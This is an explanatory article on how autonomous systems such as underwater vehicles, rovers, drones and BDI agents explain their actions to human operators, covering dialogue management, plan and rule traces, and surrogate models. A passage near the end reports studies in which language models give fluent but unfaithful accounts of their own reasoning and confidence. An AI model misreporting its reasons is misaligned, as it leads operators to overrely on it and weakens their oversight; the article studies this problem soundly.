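# Explaining autonomous systems to their human operators: generating explanations and managing the dialogue

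## What operators ask, and the parts of a system that answers them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within limits that people have set. Examples include underwater survey vehicles, teams of robots in nuclear stores, self-driving cars, and software agents that work through tasks on a computer. The system's operator is the person who supervises it and can question, correct or stop it. Operators often see what a system does without seeing why, so engineers have built interfaces that give the reason in ordinary language, usually through a typed or spoken conversation. These interfaces have two main components. The explanation generator turns the rationale, meaning the internal states and steps that led the system to an action, into a message. The dialogue manager tracks the conversation and decides what the interface does next.

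*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, an interface for people who supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. It puts a chat window next to a chart of the vehicle's predicted path. In one example conversation, a vehicle starts to spiral upward and the operator asks why. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence. The vehicle may be taking a GPS fix at the start of a survey area, Survey0, to improve the quality of its data, or it may be moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. Later, a notice appears that the vehicle has reached Survey0. The operator asks whether MIRIAM can now confirm the reason, and it returns only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

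GPS signals do not travel far through seawater, so an underwater vehicle must surface to correct its estimated position. Spiralling up is normal, though it may not look that way to someone on shore. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* that valid behaviour can confuse an operator into aborting a mission.

MIRIAM's first answer was uncertain because the computer on shore did not yet have enough data to tell which of two manoeuvres the vehicle's onboard software had already selected. A vehicle deep under water can send data only by sound. When Robb, Willners and colleagues (2018) took MIRIAM to a Scottish sea loch for *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, they used acoustic modems that carried at most 13.9 kilobits per second over at most 3.5 kilometres. According to *Towards Explaining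 Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022), when an underwater vehicle does something unexpected, the control room typically has very little or no information to explain it.

### Who operators are and what they need to understand

Operators' work ranges from steering a robot by hand to watching one that rarely needs help. *Attune* (2026) lists pavement delivery robots and search-and-rescue robots among those that people monitor from a distance, either by watching camera feeds continuously or by waiting for an alert. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a remote operator is responsible for a fleet of self-driving cars and steps in when one cannot resolve a situation, either by driving it remotely or by giving it assistance. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) recommends that an interface for that kind of assistance emphasise the reason for the takeover.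 The operator needs to know why a car stopped before they can help it.

Operators are responsible for machines that they usually did not build and cannot see directly, and that may have changed the plan. In the software that MIRIAM connects to, for example, a person can assign survey objectives to particular vehicles before launch, but the vehicles may redistribute them during the mission to suit the currents and their own capabilities. Robb and colleagues name this as one source of operators' doubt about whether a mission is going as it should.

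Developers need different explanations from operators. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) contrasts lay users, who may be content with a simple account that assumes little background, with engineers, who prefer fine technical detail about a model's internals. Existing tools tend to favour engineers. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, observe that some systems able to answer "why?" and "why not?" do it through debugging features, which may suit only programmers. A passenger in a self-driving car, by contrast, usually has no training and has only one vehicle to think about. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) groups remote operators with pedestrians and cyclists, as people outside the vehicle. This grouping hides the differences that matter most here, because an operator has training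 and a duty to intervene, and may have several vehicles to watch. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend less detail in an emergency, when reading a long answer could use up the time left to avert the danger. They add that too much information can delay operators' decisions even when there is no emergency.

The same facts can explain an event to one person and fail to explain it to another. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) includes a working group's definition based on this point. It says that a representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the thing. The group's example is a navigation system that leads a driver off the motorway and straight back on because it has received a message about an accident. The message log explains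 the detour to an engineer, but the average driver needs the same information as a symbol on the map or a line of text. The definition separates information from representation because gathering the one and producing the other are different engineering jobs.

The definition doesn't say what understanding is, and for operators two ideas from psychology fill the gap. One is the mental model, the operator's picture of what a system does (the functional part) and how it works (the structural part). An operator who has learned that the vehicle surfaces before a survey has some of the functional part. One who also knows the rule that forbids GPS fixes during certain transits has some of the structural part, and can predict what the vehicle will do in new situations. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues connect "why" answers with the functional part and "why not" answers with the structural part. They cite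 a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami in which both kinds of answer increased people's understanding of a system, but only "why" answers increased their trust.

The other idea is situation awareness, which concerns the present moment, whereas a mental model persists from one mission to the next. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) restates Mica Endsley's standard 1995 definition as three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. For the spiralling vehicle, the operator perceives that the depth is decreasing, comprehends that the vehicle is on its way to a GPS fix, and projects that it will dive again and begin the survey.

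Researchers have since matched a kind of explanation to each level, though they differ somewhat on the first. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), a first-level explanation describes the current state of the world, a second-level one describes the agent's current decision-making, and a third-level one gives whatever lets the user predict the agent's behaviour. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) starts with what the machine decided, then explains why and what it will decide next time. Operators need to know both the state of the world and the decision. For example, someone who knows only that the vehicle has changed course does not know about the obstacle that caused the change.

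Endsley's model treats situation awareness and decision-making as separate stages, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators can make bad decisions even when their awareness is excellent.

### The questions they ask

Six kinds of question cover most of what an operator wants from the underwater vehicle.

| Question | Example | What the answer has to draw on |
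|---|---|---|
| What? | What is the vehicle doing? | Its current objective and status |
| Why? | Why is it spiralling up? | The goal, rule or condition that triggered the behaviour |
| Why not? | Why is it not doing a GPS fix? | The rule or condition that blocks the alternative |
| What if? | What would it do if it met an obstacle on the way to Survey0? | The decision process, or a model of it, run with one input changed |
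| How sure? | Can you confirm now that this is a GPS fix? | The evidence for each candidate reason |
| What next? | What will it do after the fix, and when will it finish? | The remaining plan and its timing |

*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), a shorter paper on MIRIAM, gives example answers to some of these questions. When asked what the vehicle is doing, the interface replies that it is in transit to a target point and has about 15 minutes to go, which also partly answers "what next?". When asked why the vehicle is not taking a GPS fix, the interface replies with high confidence that the rules do not allow one during that transit.

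A system can answer a "why not?" question about a past action in nearly the same way as a "why?" question. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a wheeled rover in a store for nuclear waste that was heading for waypoint B, detected an obstacle, and went to C. "Why did you go to C instead of B?" calls for a contrastive explanation, one that answers "why this and not that?", and the rover's stored record contains everything needed to answer it. An inspector's question, "why can't you go to waypoint X?", is harder to answer because the rover has never tried to go there. The software has to do a dry run: it gives the decision-making component the instruction, lets it fail, and reports what blocked it, in this case a rule about the minimum distance from the waste drums. "What if?" questions, whose answers are counterfactual explanations, also require someone or something to work out a situation that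 has not occurred. A builder who wants to support questions about things that have not happened must plan for them early, because a log alone is not enough to answer them.

Few researchers have counted how often people ask each kind of question. The largest count concerns household robots. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people short videos and written reports of robots cleaning, cooking and folding clothes, and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want to ask the robot. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4%, questions about its abilities 12.6%, and questions about how well the task had gone 10.7%. "Why" questions came fourth at 9.8%, and only 28% of those named an alternative. Participants rated questions about how the robot would handle possible problems as the most important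 for it to be able to answer, although these were only 6.1% of the total. "Why" questions had the second-lowest average importance rating.

That is awkward for a research field that has concentrated on "why" questions. The percentages should not be applied to a control room, though, because only four of the participants had ever programmed a robot, and most of the material showed tasks going smoothly, whereas operators tend to ask when something looks wrong. Operators probably do share the wish to know how a system would cope with trouble, since coping with trouble is their job. Within the sample, people with more robot experience asked more of those questions, and novices asked more about simple facts.

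### One question, followed through the system

The operator's typed question about the spiral passes through five steps before an answer appears, and a follow-up sends the conversation round again.

To interpret a question, the system converts the operator's words into a formal representation of the request, such as a "why" question about a particular vehicle and the behaviour "spiralling up". MIRIAM does this with hand-written rules. The rules also take in names from the current mission plan, so an operator can refer to "auv1" without a programmer having entered that name beforehand.

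**Updating the dialogue state.** The dialogue state is the dialogue manager's record of what the operator has asked, what the system has answered and what remains open. The manager adds the formal request to this record and sends out an instruction to find reasons for the spiral. The record also lets the interface interpret incomplete questions. If the operator asks for one vehicle's battery level and then types only "What about vehicle1?", the system has to take the rest of the question from the previous turn. Dialogue managers range from fixed scripts to programs that reason over the whole conversation, and MIRIAM needs only a fairly simple one.

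**Fetching the rationale.** This step takes in the instruction and the shore computer's information about the mission. MIRIAM stores that information in a database, which it updates by repeatedly polling the vehicles' control software. To find reasons, it checks the mission's current status and history against a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that an expert supplied by talking through recordings of missions. It then outputs a set of candidate reasons, each with a numerical likelihood. For the spiral, these are the GPS fix and the move to safe depth.

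**Content selection.** This step chooses which parts of the rationale to mention and in how much detail. In the example, it keeps both candidate reasons and the purpose of the GPS fix, which is to get better survey data. A stricter selection could have kept only the more likely reason or left out the purpose. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared such choices in an experiment with 21 people who work on underwater vehicles.

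**Surface realisation** turns the shortlist into sentences. MIRIAM fills templates, which are prewritten sentences with slots for data such as the name of the survey area or the depth. It describes confidence above 80% as high, 40% to 80% as medium, and anything lower as low. The team set those thresholds in consultation with the expert.

The interface then reports, without being asked, that the vehicle has reached Survey0. The operator now knows that the evidence has changed, which is presumably why their next message asks for confirmation. The dialogue state still contains the open question, so the program checks the tree again against the newer data. One candidate is now well ahead of the other. In the shorter paper, the operator also asks why the vehicle is doing a GPS fix at all, so the system has to explain its last answer.

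Any of these steps can fail without the others detecting it. The system may misread a question and give a good answer to something the operator did not ask, or use a stale database and give a well-phrased account of where the vehicle was ten minutes ago. It is hard to tell from the replies alone which step went wrong, so it is useful to record what passes between the steps. Luckcuck and colleagues propose routing all of a robot's information through the components that decide and explain, because behaviour that arises anywhere else will be difficult to explain.

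### Faithful and plausible explanations

An answer can pass through the whole chain, read well, and still give the wrong cause. Greenyer and colleagues' report gives the example of someone asking a self-driving car, "Why is the car braking?" The car might be braking because the road ahead is in poor condition, because there is a speed limit, or because it needs to move into the exit lane, and most people would accept any of these reasons. If the car braked for the exit, "there is a speed limit here" is a plausible explanation because it sounds right to people, and it may even be true of the road. It is not a faithful explanation, because the speed limit did not cause the braking. An operator who believed it would check the speed limits rather than the route.

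A faithful explanation gives the system's real reasons, even when they are bad. If the rover in the waste store turned away from an obstacle that was only a sensor error, the faithful answer is that it detected an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest attaching the image of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check it. Faithfulness is useful here because it exposes the mistake, which a merely plausible explanation would tend to hide.

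MIRIAM takes its reasons from an expert's account of the vehicle, not from the vehicle's own software. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect the explanations to match operators' mental models because the expert belongs to the same group of users. This is an argument that the explanations are plausible, but whether they are also faithful depends on whether the expert's account is correct.

Gavriilidis and colleagues found an unfaithful message in a system of a different design. They trained a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one, to predict which behaviour a marine vehicle was carrying out. It was right about 90% of the time in simulation. In one of the four situations they illustrate, the survey had already started, but the value of one input led the model to a false explanation. The component that wrote the sentence checked its syntax, as it did for the correct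 ones, so an operator could not tell from the grammar which message to believe.

Large language models widen this gap because they write convincingly whether or not they have the facts. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to a robot's logs may make up an answer that resembles what robots usually do. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) points out that even with logs in the prompt, nothing guarantees that the model's account matches the reasoning of the robot's controller. The problem is worse when the language model is the autonomous system and has to explain itself. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to the workings behind either. They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive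 even when the model's answer was wrong, and they conclude that in high-stakes settings a fluent but unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation.

The "how sure?" question has the same problem. MIRIAM computes its confidence from mission data, but a language model's report of uncertainty is more generated text. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes how such reports shifted when the framing changed, even though the model's functional state stayed the same.

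However, there is evidence that models' explanations of their own behaviour carry real information about how they decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave these explanations to other models, which used them to predict that behaviour. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. But most of those errors remained, and the predictors were programs, so the result does not show that a person reading the same explanations would know when to doubt them.

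A plausible but wrong explanation can lead an operator to overrely on the system, which means accepting its actions or advice when they are wrong. If the vehicle had been rising because of a fault, "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" would still have sounded plausible because the vehicle was close to its survey area, and the operator would have had good reason to wait for it to dive again.

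## Reading the reasons from stored plans, goals and rules

The most direct way to guard against a plausible but wrong explanation is to build it from the same material the system acts on. Some systems store that material as rules, plans or goals that another program can read. The explanation generator can then look up the reason, whereas MIRIAM had to rely on an expert's account of the vehicle.

### Rules

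Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, have explained their reasoning from stored rules since MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on a scale up to 1, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could conclude an identity, and each condition it could not yet settle became a new goal. When it needed a fact that only the physician had, it asked for it.

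*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded its reasoning in a "history tree". Each node holds a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN tried for it, and the reason any rule failed. The command WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves back down. In the paper's example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays the rule that needs the answer, the conditions already met, and the rule's goal, which is to find the organism's category. A second WHY shows that MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity. When the physician asks HOW it established one of the conditions already met, MYCIN cites another rule. When the physician asks about the gram stain, it replies that the physician supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

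The tree also supports "why not?" questions. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found the one rule that could have concluded streptococcus and reported that this rule requires a round organism, whereas the patient's was rod-shaped. MYCIN could answer only because it also stored the rules that failed. Gilbert (1989) points out in *Explanation and dialogue* that a trace of only the successful rules cannot be used to answer such questions.

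These explanations were faithful because they came from the record of what had run, but they served many people badly. They began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, the earliest version printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team then translated the rules into English. Gilbert lists several faults in such traces. They followed the layout of the knowledge base, which users often found hard to understand. They were also repetitive, mentioned internal arithmetic, gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview, and were not adapted to what the user already knew.

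Better editing could fix some of that, but it could not supply knowledge that nobody had put in. Clancey described this problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), after trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, but the system did not contain the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Physicians who followed such rules often could not say why they were correct. The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to understand. Sometimes a rule's author had arranged the conditions deliberately without recording why, and sometimes the order only reflected when someone had typed the rules in. A trace can remind people who already know the rules, but it gives anyone else no way to judge the steps.

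The underwater vehicle has the same gap. MIRIAM's reply that the rules do not allow a GPS fix during a certain transit is correct, but it does not help an operator who suspects that the rule should not apply today. Clancey's remedy was to attach the missing reasons to the rules. A demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. The rule about alcoholism, for example, became an account of how organisms from the mouth reach the lungs of a person with weakened defences. He advised against replacing the rules with this causal story, because experts do not usually reason through it when they diagnose. A builder can do the same by asking the expert for the reason behind each rule and storing it next to the rule.

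### Plans

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can start, and effects. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines a causal link as two actions and a fact that the earlier action brings about and the later one needs. For example, a robot moves to a location because it must be there to prepare an object. To explain an action, a program follows the causal links from that action forward to the goal.

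Suppose the underwater vehicle must survey either Area 1 or Area 2 and finish with at least 25% of its battery left for the journey home. It starts at survey depth with 70%, and the planner returns a five-step plan.

| Step | Needs | Effects | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Travel to Area 2 | At survey depth | At Area 2; position no longer accurate | 10% |
| 2. Surface | At survey depth | At the surface; no longer at survey depth | 5% |
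| 3. Take a GPS fix | At the surface | Position accurate | 5% |
| 4. Dive | At the surface | At survey depth; no longer at the surface | 5% |
| 5. Survey Area 2 | At Area 2, at survey depth, position accurate | Survey done | 15% |

The operator asks, "Why surface now?" Surfacing lets the vehicle take a GPS fix, the fix makes its position accurate, and the survey needs an accurate position. The survey is the goal, so the chain ends there, and the answer is "To take a GPS fix, because the survey needs an accurate position." The table also shows why the vehicle surfaces now. Travelling under water makes the position estimate less accurate, so a fix before step 1 would be wasted, and the survey cannot begin without one.

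Diving also requires the vehicle to be at the surface, so a program that followed every link in the table could wrongly reply that the vehicle is surfacing in order to dive. The program has to discard links in which the later action only restores what the earlier one undid.

"Why not go to Area 1?" needs a different method, because the plan has no action there to trace. The vehicle is at survey depth, so nothing prevents the journey itself. The program has to impose the operator's choice on the planner and check the result. It should require a survey of Area 1, not just a visit, or the planner could send the vehicle there and then on to Area 2. If Area 1 is further away and the journey uses 25% of the battery, the same five steps use 55% and leave 15%. The program can then answer, "Surveying Area 1 would leave 15% of the battery, and the mission requires 25%." An operator with a recovery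 ship close to Area 1 can then decide to relax the requirement.

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) proposed this procedure in *Explainable Planning* and tried it on a standard test problem with two planetary rovers. A user asks why Rover1 did not take a rock sample that the plan gives to Rover0. With Rover0's sampling action removed, the best plan the planner finds takes 63 time units instead of 53, so the reply is that the alternative is worse. The user may then ask why Rover1 does everything in the new plan. When the planner is told to use Rover0 for something, it sends that rover on a journey that achieves nothing. Comparing these plans shows only that the alternatives are no better. Fox and colleagues take the real explanation from the problem's specification, which shows that Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and that only Rover1 carries a camera suited to the remaining task.

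*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) deals with the pointless journey by requiring the user's suggested action to contribute to a goal, although the method can still allow some unnecessary actions. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies the approach to systems that mix discrete actions with continuously changing quantities, and its web interface lets users choose contrastive questions about a plan from a collection. The method replans repeatedly to find the best alternative to the original plan, which makes the comparison fairer than using the first alternative found.

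Real plans are harder to read than a five-row example. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, by Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, models an inspection vehicle that must be at a surface point to communicate with base, recharge or check its hardware. The explanation for the same ascent would depend on which of these came next. An action and the reason for it may also be hours apart. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that adjusted a transformer early in the afternoon because the evening peak would leave no room to do so. Planners are also poor at proving that no plan exists, so on a large problem the program may only be able to report that it did not find one.

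### Goals and beliefs

A planner works out a sequence of actions from scratch. A belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, selects from a library of ready-made plans as events occur. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Engineers can draw its options as a tree of goals and plans. A small one for the spiralling vehicle might look like this:

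- Plan: survey Area 2 (do both steps in order)
  - Goal: get an accurate position (choose one plan)
    - Plan: take a GPS fix, if surfacing is allowed (do all steps in order)
      - Goal: reach the surface (choose one action)
        - Spiral up, if there is room to turn
        - Climb in a straight line
      - Read the GPS signal
      - Dive
    - Plan: measure the distance to a beacon, if one is in range
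    - Plan: match the seabed to a stored map, if the map covers the area
  - Run the survey

The vehicle is allowed to surface and has room to turn, the map covers the area, and no beacon is in range. The vehicle spirals up, and the operator asks why.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an algorithm for finding the reasons for an action. It starts at the action and works up through the plans above it, which supply the desires (to survey Area 2 and to take a GPS fix). The conditions along the way supply beliefs (there is room to turn, and surfacing is allowed). Options that the agent could not take supply another belief, that no beacon is in range. Options that it could have taken but did not supply preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings (spiralling over a straight climb, and a GPS fix over the map).

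That makes seven reasons, which is a lot for one manoeuvre. The algorithm has already dropped the goal "get an accurate position", because it leaves out goals that offer a choice of plans and treats the chosen plan as more informative. That goal would have been the most useful part of the explanation for an operator who does not know what a GPS fix is for.

Naming an alternative shortens the answer, because the algorithm can leave out reasons that do not affect the choice between the two actions. The answer to "Why spiral up instead of climbing in a straight line?" has only two reasons: there is room to turn, and the agent prefers spiralling. The answer to "Why spiral up instead of using a beacon?" still has six, since only the wish to survey Area 2 drops out. In Winikoff's own example, an agent that fetches coffee, the explanation shrinks from six reasons to two. He also generated 1,000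 random trees of at least 20 nodes each and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action. When the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive one stayed about the same however long the full one was.

Winikoff then tested whether people benefit from explanations. He recruited members of the public online and assigned each to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about two systems, a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. Of 161 responses, he excluded 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, leaving 104. Participants who received explanations rated their quality and level of detail, and how well they understood the system. All participants reported how much they trusted each system and whether it had acted correctly. At the end,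 they all saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them.

| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive ahead in two scenarios, full ahead in two, no clear preference in two |
| Trust, median on a 5-point scale | Pancake robot 3.5 against 3.0 (p = 0.009); drone 3.67 against 3.17 (p = 0.042) |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six (p = 0.005 and 0.040) |
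| Participants' own sense of understanding | Higher in one scenario of six (p = 0.041) |
| Quality and level of detail | No significant difference |

Neither kind of explanation, however, raised trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex put people off. People's general trust in technology also correlated with their trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38).

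The result on understanding is weak, since one p-value just under 0.05 in six tests could easily be chance. The drone's trust result may be partly due to an error in the full explanation. The drone is delivering supplies in two of its three scenarios, but the full explanation printed in the paper's supplement gives its task as guiding a first responder. The contrastive version avoids this error because it omits the task. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust was the right response, and the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would help an operator notice a misbehaving system.

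The usefulness of a contrastive explanation depends heavily on which alternative it uses. In one scenario, the drone's battery is low and it heads for a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it was not at the station. This is correct but omits the low battery, which is what most people would want to know. Participants preferred the full explanation. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative themselves, which a control-room interface could do by asking, "Instead of what?"

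Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also found that people want to know the circumstances behind an action. They described a kitchen robot's surprising actions to 33 students and academics, who rated six versions of an explanation for usefulness from 1 to 5. The version that gave only the goal scored 1.59. One that gave the key circumstances, such as the dishwasher being closed and the robot's hands being too full to open it, scored 4.38, and one that listed the robot's beliefs at length scored 3.88. Their algorithm gathers the conditions attached to the current plan and the plans above it, then adds the robot's next steps up to the first that changes one of those conditions. For the dishwasher, it reports that the door is closed and that the robot is going over to open it. The ratings are of written scenarios, but they suggest that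 a robot that can give only one reason should usually give the circumstances rather than the goal.

### Arguments that the operator can challenge

Another approach treats the system's decision as a claim and lets the operator ask for the reasons behind each part, whereas the methods so far return a finished answer. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) gives a pattern for justifying an action: the system should take it because its precondition holds now, taking it leads to a new state, and it achieves a goal. Each pattern in the paper comes with critical questions that the user can ask about its premises.

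In 2014, Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues demonstrated the approach in *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation*, using a drone that takes photographs and normally lands at its base. In their example, the drone announces that it will fly to airfield B instead. When the operator asks why it rejected the base, the system replies that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. When the operator asks about airfield A, the system replies that visibility is too low for a visual landing and that an automated landing is impossible because it has detected no instrument landing system there.

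The system bases these replies on a set of rules. Some are strict, and others, such as landing at base, hold only by default. An argument is a chain of rules that ends in a conclusion, and arguments can attack one another. The system accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects those that an accepted argument defeats, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here, the malfunction defeats the default of landing at base. The operator can keep asking until the replies reach facts in the system's knowledge base, much as MYCIN's HOW ended at the physician's own answer.

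An explanation is most useful when it stops at facts, because the operator may know better. An operator who has just heard from airfield A that the fog has lifted can see which premise is out of date. In Caminada and colleagues' design, the operator then adds the new information and the system replans. Their demonstrator mainly explained plans that people had prepared beforehand, and they gave no results from users. Still, unlike a one-way explanation, the approach gives an operator who disagrees a way to change the plan.

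### Where stored reasons go wrong

An explanation read from a stored model is only as accurate as the model. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater inspection whose plan assumed a clear route between two waypoints. At time 215 the vehicle observed that the route did not exist. Until then, an explanation that relied on the route would have matched the plan but been false. The planning software kept a list of the facts that the remaining steps depended on, so it could immediately identify the move scheduled for time 401 as impossible and give that as the reason for replanning. This safeguard works only for facts that the vehicle can sense. The operator's understanding may also differ from the system's model, and a technique called model reconciliation explains that difference.

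Size is a separate difficulty. Caminada and colleagues consider it infeasible for a person to inspect an autonomous system's whole knowledge base, so they use questions about the plan to select the relevant part. "Why not?" questions are the hardest to handle this way. A successful deduction usually has one trace, but Gilbert notes that a failed one has an indefinite number of possible reasons, nearly all irrelevant.

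Vocabulary is another problem. The inspection vehicle's plan begins with "navigation auv wp0 wp10", followed by a duration, and its developers concede that people who are not planning experts would struggle to follow it. The 2014 drone system answered in English, but the operator had to type its internal symbols to ask a question, such as "alpA" for an automated landing at airfield A. Translating symbols is fairly easy when each one stands for something the operator recognises. It is much harder for the quantities that guide a planner's search, such as its estimate of the distance left to the goal. Fox and colleagues regard those quantities as the wrong vocabulary for an explanation, and they separate making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner chose it. Causal links help the operator make sense of the plan by showing what surfacing contributes to the survey. They would be the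 same if the planner had reached that plan by an entirely different search.

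## Recovering the reasons when the system does not store them

Many controllers contain no plans, goals or rules that another program could read. A neural network that steers a car computes a path from camera images using millions of multiplications, none of which corresponds to a reason such as "because a cyclist is close". Other controllers do run on readable rules, but the company that sells them may not give access to the team building the operator's interface. In both cases, the team must either reconstruct the reasons from outside or change the controller so that it produces them.

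Builders have five main ways to recover reasons that a system does not store. The link between the explanation and the decision matters most, because it determines how far an operator can rely on the explanation.

| Method | What the builder needs | What links the explanation to the decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's spoken account, turned into a decision tree | An expert and recorded missions | The expert's understanding of the system | The real cause is missing from the tree |
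| Surrogate model | Logs of the system's inputs and behaviour | Imitation of what the system does | Right behaviour, wrong cause |
| Rationale generation | Many examples of people explaining similar actions | Only the situation and the action | A convincing story |
| Named concepts inside the controller | Access to the network and many labelled scenes | The controller computes its decision from the concepts | The concept's name does not match what triggered it |
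| A language model's stated reasoning | A model that writes text before it acts | Varies from model to model | The text omits what drove the action |

### Asking an expert

MIRIAM, the interface that explains the spiralling vehicle, takes its reasons from an expert who talked through recorded missions while watching them in the same display software that operators use. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call this the "speak-aloud" method. They argue that it would work for deep neural networks as well as for rule-based systems, because it doesn't require inspecting the vehicle's control software. The method also keeps explanations at the level of mission events, such as the start of a survey, which operators can follow on their chart.

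The tree works well with little data because MIRIAM adjusts the likelihood of each reason as reports come in. But that likelihood only compares the reasons in the tree. If a buoyancy fault lifted the vehicle just short of its survey area, and the expert had never seen such a fault in the recordings, MIRIAM would still choose between a GPS fix and a move to safe depth. The vehicle's arrival at Survey0 would then probably raise MIRIAM's confidence in the wrong answer.

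The 80% threshold for "high confidence" also came from talking to the expert, so answers with that label may not be right more than 80% of the time. A builder can check this after a mission by comparing the interface's answers with the recovered vehicle's full log, which shows the manoeuvre the vehicle was performing.

The method is also slow to update. Gavriilidis and colleagues point out that companies keep adding behaviours to their autonomy software, and that updating the explanations to match takes considerable time and effort. With a hand-made tree, each new behaviour may require another session with the expert.

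### Training a model to imitate the controller

Gavriilidis and colleagues therefore had a program learn the tree from data. They still interviewed an expert and drew a tree from the interview, but they used it mainly to decide which of the vehicle's internal messages to record. They then ran ten simulated missions, averaging 22.5 minutes each, and collected 5,056 snapshots. Each snapshot contained the vehicle's behaviour, which was one of six, including transit, survey and holding position. It also contained five other facts: whether a plan was ready, what the current objective was, whether the objective had stayed the same, what kind of progress the vehicle was making, and whether it had found an obstacle.

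From these snapshots the program learned which combinations of facts go with which behaviour. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* describes the simplest way to get an explanation from such a tree. The software takes the vehicle's current state and follows the branches down to a behaviour, and the conditions along that path are the reason. When the vehicle starts avoiding an obstacle, for example, the path includes the question "was an obstacle found?", and the explanation generator receives the behaviour, its cause and the time.

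Using a readable model barely reduced accuracy. The tree, with at most 15 end points, predicted the behaviour correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for a neural network that took about six times as long to train. In a real trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston, the tree was right on 99% of 1,331 snapshots.

The rise from 90% to 99% overstates the improvement because the trial was an easier test. For practical reasons, it left out the hold-position behaviour, which the tree had often confused with others in simulation. In the remaining errors, the tree confused surveying with transit. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that in both simulation and the trial, the tree lacked some internal state that the real controller was using.

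Even perfect agreement would not show that the tree predicts the controller's behaviour for the controller's reasons. Suppose the underwater vehicle takes a GPS fix whenever its estimated position error passes a limit, and in every recorded mission this happens at the end of the long transit to a survey area. A tree with no access to the error estimate could learn the rule "take a fix when a survey is about to start" and match the controller in every snapshot. If an operator then plans two surveys side by side and asks whether the vehicle will surface between them, the tree will wrongly predict that it will. The vehicle will stay down because it has barely moved and its estimated error is still below the limit.

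More recordings of the same kind of mission would not reveal the error. The builder has to simulate two adjacent surveys, which breaks the coincidence, and compare the controller with the surrogate. Every "what if?" answer from a surrogate needs a similar check, because it describes what the surrogate would do, and the controller might do something else.

An average over snapshots also gives little weight to the moments operators care about. The ten simulated missions yielded a snapshot every few seconds, so long stretches of steady transit count for far more than the few seconds in which the vehicle switches to a different behaviour. Neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, so unless the builder holds out whole missions for testing, the test data will contain close copies of the training data and the score will overstate the model's performance.

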